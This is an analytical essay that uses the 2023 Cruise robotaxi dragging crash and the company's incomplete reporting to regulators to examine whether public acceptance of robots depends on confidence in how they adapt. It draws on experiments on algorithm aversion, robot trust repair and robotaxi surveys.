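A woman walked into a crossing against a red signal and paused in the path of a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car started to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her, which slowed it only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. The police found the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault.

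The Cruise car ran over her and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. Its laser sensors had detected only her raised leg just before the impact, and the software wrongly concluded that the car had hit something with its side. The car was designed to make an emergency stop and stay still after a frontal collision with a person, but to pull over after a side collision. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software looked for a better place to stop.

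The car drove forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath, and never recognised that she was there. It stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

The Cruise case shows little sign of Matthias's responsibility gap. Nobody at Cruise intended or expected the dragging, but investigators traced it to a collision detector, a map and a rule about pulling over, all of which were Cruise's responsibility. Cruise soon developed an update that it said would have kept the car still.

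Early news stories blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan, and the company's leaders focused on correcting them. At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director posted about the dragging in an internal chat. More than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise met regulators that day. Staff planned to show officials a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, including those with NHTSA and California's DMV, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the dragging clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. When the video played properly for the city's transport, police and fire officials that afternoon, they asked about the dragging and Cruise's staff discussed it.

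Reporters saw a shorter video that ended before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian. The California Public Utilities Commission (2023) filed a declaration by one of its employees, who said a Cruise representative had told her by telephone that the car stopped immediately. She said he did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian or offer her a video. He told Cruise's investigators that he had offered one, and the investigators found internal messages that supported his account.

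Cruise's written reports to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash also omitted the dragging. The company sent NHTSA the full video on 3 October but didn't send it to the DMV until ten days later.

| Date | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise files a recall covering 950 driving systems |
| 14 December 2023 | Cruise announces that it will cut 24% of its staff |
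| June 2024 | The utilities commission imposes a penalty of $112,500 |
| 30 September 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay NHTSA $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay a criminal fine of $500,000 |
| 10 December 2024 | General Motors stops funding the robotaxi business |

The commission fined Cruise the maximum it could, $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). NHTSA also required Cruise to summarise software updates that it expected to affect how its cars drove, so the regulator would hear about later changes as well as crashes.

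Investigators disagreed about Cruise's intentions. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence didn't establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. Ten months later, the company accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The admission deserves more weight on the question of intent, although Cruise made it in an agreement that let the company avoid a trial.

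Quinn Emanuel's report is still useful, since its lawyers interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. But the lawyers worked for Cruise and General Motors and didn't interview the regulators. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) also noted that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about General Motors' own.

The three payments total about $2.1 million, or 0.02% of the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into Cruise since 2016. Losing the permits was far more serious because it ended Cruise's driverless service in San Francisco, but the crash may not be the main reason the business closed. Mathews (2024), in *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*, reported that General Motors cited the time and money needed to expand, along with growing competition.

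Cruise reportedly settled with the injured woman, according to a headline in ABC7 News' *Cruise fined for delaying report on SF robotaxi dragging incident* (2024). She may therefore have received compensation even though the public explanation was late and incomplete.

Quinn Emanuel found that nobody at Cruise had taken charge of ensuring that every regulator received all the important facts. Different employees attended different meetings, some without having seen the full video, and a paralegal had the main responsibility for the reports to NHTSA. A robotaxi company can avoid this by making one senior person responsible, before launch, for sending every regulator the same written account of what the car did up to its final stop.

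## Does acceptance depend on confidence in adaptation?

California suspended Cruise's permits partly because of how the company had reported its crash, so in that case a regulator stopped accepting a system after losing confidence in the people behind it. In the TIGARS notes by Bloomfield and colleagues, Takeyama and Kinoshita propose a much broader, untested thesis that society will accept robots only if stakeholders have confidence beforehand in adaptation, failure response and accountability.

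The claim that acceptance depends on confidence in adaptation could be normative, meaning that people *should* have this confidence before anyone exposes them to the risk. No survey can refute that, just as hospitals must still explain operations even if patients sign consent forms without reading them. The claim could also be descriptive, meaning that people *will* refuse a robot if they lack this confidence, which could easily be false.

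Because this is an "only if" claim, a counterexample would be someone who accepts the robot without any confidence in how it will adapt. Someone who trusts a company's update process but still refuses to ride does not contradict the claim.

### Whether people rely more on a machine that learns

If confidence in adaptation matters, people should rely more on a machine after watching it improve. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, tested this with 452 people recruited online, who had to forecast how many calls a call centre would receive on a given day. The participants had eight practice rounds and then a ninth in which accuracy earned them a bonus. In the ninth round they made an estimate, saw an adviser's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers measured the weight each person gave to the advice:

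weight = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

For example, someone who first guessed 4,000 calls, received advice of 5,000 and moved to 4,600 gave the advice a weight of 60%. Some participants believed the adviser was an industry expert, and others believed it was prediction software. During practice, some saw the adviser's errors shrink from 12% to 4.5%, others saw them stay around 5 or 6% before ending at 4.5%, and a third group had no adviser.

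| What participants had seen of the adviser | Weight given to software | Weight given to the human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| Errors that did not shrink | 39.9% | 64.2% |
| Errors that shrank | 63.6% | 54.9% |

Seeing the software improve raised the weight people gave it by 24 percentage points, even though the improving version had been less accurate on average during practice. This is good evidence that people care about adaptation when they can see it. But the people who gave the software the most weight had never seen it perform and knew little about it except that the product was said to have a long history. On the descriptive reading, they should have been among the most reluctant. Those who saw no improvement relied on the software less but did not ignore it.

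*How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) reports seven studies on the same question. In one, 300 people chose whether a psychologist or an algorithm should assess a stranger's personality, and could earn a $1 bonus for picking the more accurate one. When participants had no information about the algorithm's record, 26.7% chose it. When they read that it had been right 80% of the time, 50.5% chose it, and when they read that it had improved to 80% over a year, 66.3% did.

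A record of past performance alone therefore raised the algorithm's share by 24 points, and evidence of improvement added another 16. Some of those 16 points may also reflect the algorithm's current accuracy. Participants read that it was 60% accurate in its first three months, 70% in its first six months and 80% in its first year. If these figures are cumulative and the work was spread evenly, the algorithm was right 90% of the time in the second half of the year. Participants who cared only about its current accuracy would therefore have had a reason to prefer it.

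The effect was smaller in their largest study, in which 800 people said whether they would prefer an art curator or an algorithm to choose a picture for them. On a scale from 0 (curator) to 100 (algorithm), evidence of learning moved the average preference from 41 to 48. That is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and people still leaned slightly towards the curator.

More recent experiments partly support this. *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) found that the preference for humans over AI shrank when both were improving. Its experiments involved 905 people and covered fields including tattoo design, law and logistics. However, *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found no bias against algorithms to begin with when people evaluated answers to economic questions.

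People may be much stricter about a robotaxi than about a forecasting or image-making tool, because a robotaxi's mistakes can injure someone. They would also find it harder to see a robotaxi improve. Berger's participants saw eight forecasts and the correct answer to each, but a passenger can't judge the latest update from eight uneventful rides.

### Trust after repeated failures

Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, argued that a single error can destroy trust an AI system has built over time, and cited the intense publicity about the first death involving Tesla's Autopilot. If that were generally true, a company would rarely get the chance to show that its robots can adapt after a failure.

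Experiments with robots suggest that trust is less fragile, at least when errors are harmless. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people each built six puzzles with a one-armed robot that deliberately failed in three of them. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or carried on as if holding a piece it had failed to grip. Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 after a faultless first puzzle to 5.69 after the first failure. Later failures had no significant further effect, and trust did not differ significantly whether the robot repeated one kind of failure or went through all three. With only 54 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

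The experimenters had told participants that the robot might make minor errors, could detect some of them, and would try to correct any it fully detected. This was a small version of what Takeyama and Kinoshita wanted, a statement beforehand of how failures would be handled. When the robot misplaced or failed to grip a piece, people trusted it more if it acknowledged the problem. But a vague apology, with a request that the person make any repairs, worked about as well as a full explanation followed by a correction.

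Other results conflict on how far trust recovers. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises in an experiment with 240 people, and none fully restored trust after three mistakes, according to the University of Michigan's *Robot*. *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that the mistakes continued, so trust may not have had time to recover. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), trust in a robot that helps people bathe dropped when it began to make errors, then returned almost to its starting level while the errors continued. The researchers weren't sure why, but thought people might have found these errors less severe than those of a feeding robot they also tested.

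Esterwood and Robert later combined 22 studies covering 3,763 participants. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that apologies and explanations worked best for repairing trust, but that the overall benefit of trying was so small that Esterwood called it "not practically meaningful".

After a robot makes a mistake, correcting it or compensating people may work better than apologizing. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), an apology during construction-style tasks improved people's view of the robot's communication more than their view of its competence, and pessimistic participants cared most about seeing a correction. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), compensation was the most effective response to repeated violations of trust and made people more willing to work with the robot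 again. These results support Takeyama and Kinoshita's emphasis on remedies and make it more plausible that a passenger who is sure of compensation will ride without asking about software updates.

Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that offered no response. A robotaxi company takes the same risk when it announces a repair, as Waymo did before its cars drove into closed freeway lanes again.

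These experiments are only a rough guide to people's acceptance of robots that change after deployment. Tabatabaei's participants spent about half an hour with their robot, and nobody updated it between puzzles. A robotaxi passenger may ride with a different version of the software every month without knowing it.

### What people say and what they do

Surveys find a lot of unease about self-driving cars. eDriving reported that in a 2025 survey by AAA, the motoring organisation, 13% of American drivers said they would trust riding in one, up from 9% a year earlier. But only 53% said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. If both figures describe the same drivers, at least a third neither said they would trust a self-driving vehicle nor ruled out riding in a robotaxi. Some may have been undecided, but refusal was less common than lack of trust.

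Americans might have been warming to robotaxis by October 2026, according to *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026). Attitudes vary a good deal by place. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found the British the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners were uncomfortable too, yet tended to believe that such cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones. Expecting the technology to improve evidently isn't enough to make people comfortable with it. That expectation also differs from confidence that a particular company will handle next month's roadworks properly.

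Between February and May 2026, researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where robotaxis already operate. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most were sceptical of the cars' safety and that only 5% had recently used a driverless ride service. But in a county of nearly ten million people, 5% is several hundred thousand, which may be enough for a commercial service. A robotaxi company needs permits, insurance and enough passengers, but it can operate without the confidence of most residents.

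In August 2023, California's utilities commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours, over the objections of the city's transport and fire officials. Protesters had been disabling the cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Passengers and the state had accepted the service, but city officials and some of the people who shared the streets with it had not, so whether "society" accepted it depends on whose decision counts.

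Later bans fit the thesis better. California's regulator acted against Cruise and later Waymo in response to what had happened in service, which is evidence that lost confidence can end acceptance. But the same regulator had allowed both services to begin without knowing how either company would cope with such a failure.

### Who can demand evidence

In *The Ecosystem of Trust* (2023), Jon Arne Glomsrud and Tita Alissa Bach ranked the people with a stake in a planned driverless ferry in Trondheim, Norway, by how severely an accident would affect them. Passengers, remote operators, kayakers and swimmers came first, followed by the ferry's makers, and then regulators, insurers and investors. Ranking the same people by their power to demand evidence about future changes almost reverses the order.

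| Stakeholder | Power to demand evidence about adaptation | Options without that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Strong, as a condition of approval | Refuse, restrict or suspend the service |
| Insurer | Strong, as a condition of cover | Charge more or exclude some risks |
| Operator | Depends on its bargaining position | Buy from another manufacturer |
| User | Weak | Travel some other way |
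| Bystander | Almost none | Complain, protest or avoid the street |

The thesis is most nearly true of regulators. Under the new UN rules, an authority that isn't satisfied with a manufacturer's safety management system can refuse approval. Even then, the authority is applying a legal requirement, which is slightly different from a psychological need for confidence.

An insurer can accept a robot it isn't confident in if the premium is high enough. Suppose claims will average $2,000 a year for each robotaxi if the company handles updates well, and $10,000 if it handles them badly. An insurer that is 90% confident the company will handle them well expects annual claims of $2,800 per car, while one that is 50% confident expects $6,000. Both can offer cover, but the second charges more. The exception is a fault that a single update spreads to every car. The claims would arrive together, and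 an insurer might refuse to cover that risk at any price it could reasonably charge.

Operators can negotiate over updates only if they buy their robots from another company. When one company both develops the driving system and runs the fleet, as Waymo does, no separate buyer can question the updates, so more depends on the regulator.

Glomsrud and Bach argue that the ferry will fail if passengers don't trust it enough to use it. They work for DNV, a company that sells assurance, and they illustrate the argument with two imagined futures, one with trust and one without. A ferry does need passengers, but they can only choose whether to board. A kayaker crossing the same canal doesn't have even that choice, so if she keeps kayaking there, it doesn't necessarily mean she has accepted the ferry.

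### Other reasons for accepting a robot

People often accept a system because it is useful. In one future that Glomsrud and Bach imagine, the ferry halves the journey to the city centre, which could persuade many people who have never thought about its software. Devitt gives a real example from online services, whose privacy policies companies can change at any time. People know this and don't trust the companies, but they agree anyway because the services are so useful. They accept a system that will change without confidence in how it will change, which the descriptive reading rules out. But a robotaxi can kill its passengers, so they may not accept such changes as readily.

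Matthew Conde, a public affairs director quoted in AAA Idaho's *For many Americans, concept of self-driving is cause for concern*, suggested that some fears may subside quickly once people have experienced self-driving cars. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite several studies in which trust grew over time despite imperfect performance, including one in which a robot's error rate stayed constant. Yet in the call-centre experiment, people relied less on software after watching it make mistakes. Both findings could hold if familiarity helps mainly when people can learn to predict a machine's errors, or rarely see any. Most robotaxi passengers rarely see errors, so their trust could grow whether or not the company handles change well.

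In the personality experiment by Reich and colleagues, a good track record had a larger effect than evidence of improvement. Waymo's equivalent is its low rate of injury crashes. How much this persuades people depends on how safe they require the cars to be, and Devitt thinks people demand much more of autonomous systems than of human drivers. Waymo's 82% reduction makes its cars about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers by this measure. That would satisfy someone who wants robotaxis to be twice as safe, but not someone who wants them to be ten times as safe.

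Few passengers can assess an update process, so they may rely on the reputation of the company that runs it or the regulator that approves it. Devitt distinguishes trust in competence from trust in integrity, and cites research on human relationships in which one failure of integrity could damage trust more than one failure of competence. If the same is true of companies, hiding a crash may damage trust more than the crash itself. Trust in a company overlaps with confidence in adaptation, since trusting an honest company partly means being confident that it will deal with problems properly. But it can also be vague goodwill towards a brand.

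People may use a robot or work beside one because they lack a choice, which looks the same as acceptance from outside. For example, a person may ride in a robotaxi because the last bus has gone, and a warehouse worker may work beside a robot because she needs the job.

Objections to robots can also have little to do with safety. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reported that job losses are Britons' greatest fear about driverless cars. Even if a company proved that it handles every update perfectly, a taxi driver would still expect to lose his living.

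A company could separate some of these explanations with an experiment on its own customers. It could show one random group of new users how it tests and withdraws updates, a second group its safety record, and a third group neither, then count how many in each group take a ride. If about half would ride anyway, detecting a change of five percentage points would take roughly 1,600 people in each group. The usual rule of thumb, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d, is

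n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is 0.5 and d is 0.05. Asking people whether they trust the company would be easier, but their answers might not match what they do at eleven o'clock on a wet night. The experiment would leave out bystanders, who have no booking to make or cancel.

### Trust that a robot hasn't earned

Anyone who believes that acceptance depends on confidence has a motive to increase confidence, but the easiest ways to do that don't make a robot safer. In another study by Reich and colleagues, 200 people could judge the quality of an artwork themselves or leave it to software. 43.6% left it to the software when the researchers called it an "algorithm", compared with 66.7% when they called it a "machine learning algorithm". The participants had been shown no evidence that either one learned anything. A robotaxi company could truthfully advertise "machine learning" even though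 its cars' software doesn't change between updates.

Berger and colleagues suggest that developers emphasise a system's ability to learn so that users will tolerate its errors. This advice is reasonable when the system does improve and its errors have minor consequences, but it is bad for a robot whose errors injure people, because users and bystanders protect themselves partly by being wary.

Suppose people cross in front of a delivery robot a million times a year, and it fails to give way once in 10,000 crossings, or 100 times a year. If 95% of people check that the robot is stopping, and anyone who checks can step back in time, there will be five collisions a year. Now suppose an advertising campaign about how the robot "learns from every trip" lowers the share who check to 70%. The robot will fail to give way as often as before, but there will be 30 collisions a year.

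Too little trust also does harm. If robotaxis had an injury rate 82% below the national rate for human drivers, every 100 million miles that people drove themselves because they distrusted robotaxis would lead to about 63 more injuries. So trust should match the evidence, which will sometimes mean lowering trust. A company that tells passengers its cars still have trouble with roadworks may lose some bookings, but passengers can then decide whether to take the freeway.

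Acceptance should depend on whether, before the service starts, someone with the power to refuse it and no stake in its success has examined how the company will handle changes and found good reasons for confidence. This is a better requirement than that everyone feel confident, which would be too strict, because some people never will and waiting for them could lead to deaths, and also too lenient, because a good slogan could produce the feeling. Ardary (2026) reported in *Poll* that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. They can support the vehicles before those protections exist and still be right to ask for them.

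The case for this requirement is strongest for bystanders, because passengers can partly protect themselves by not booking. The kayaker can't ask the questions herself, so the authority that allows the ferry onto her canal should ask them and publish the answers.
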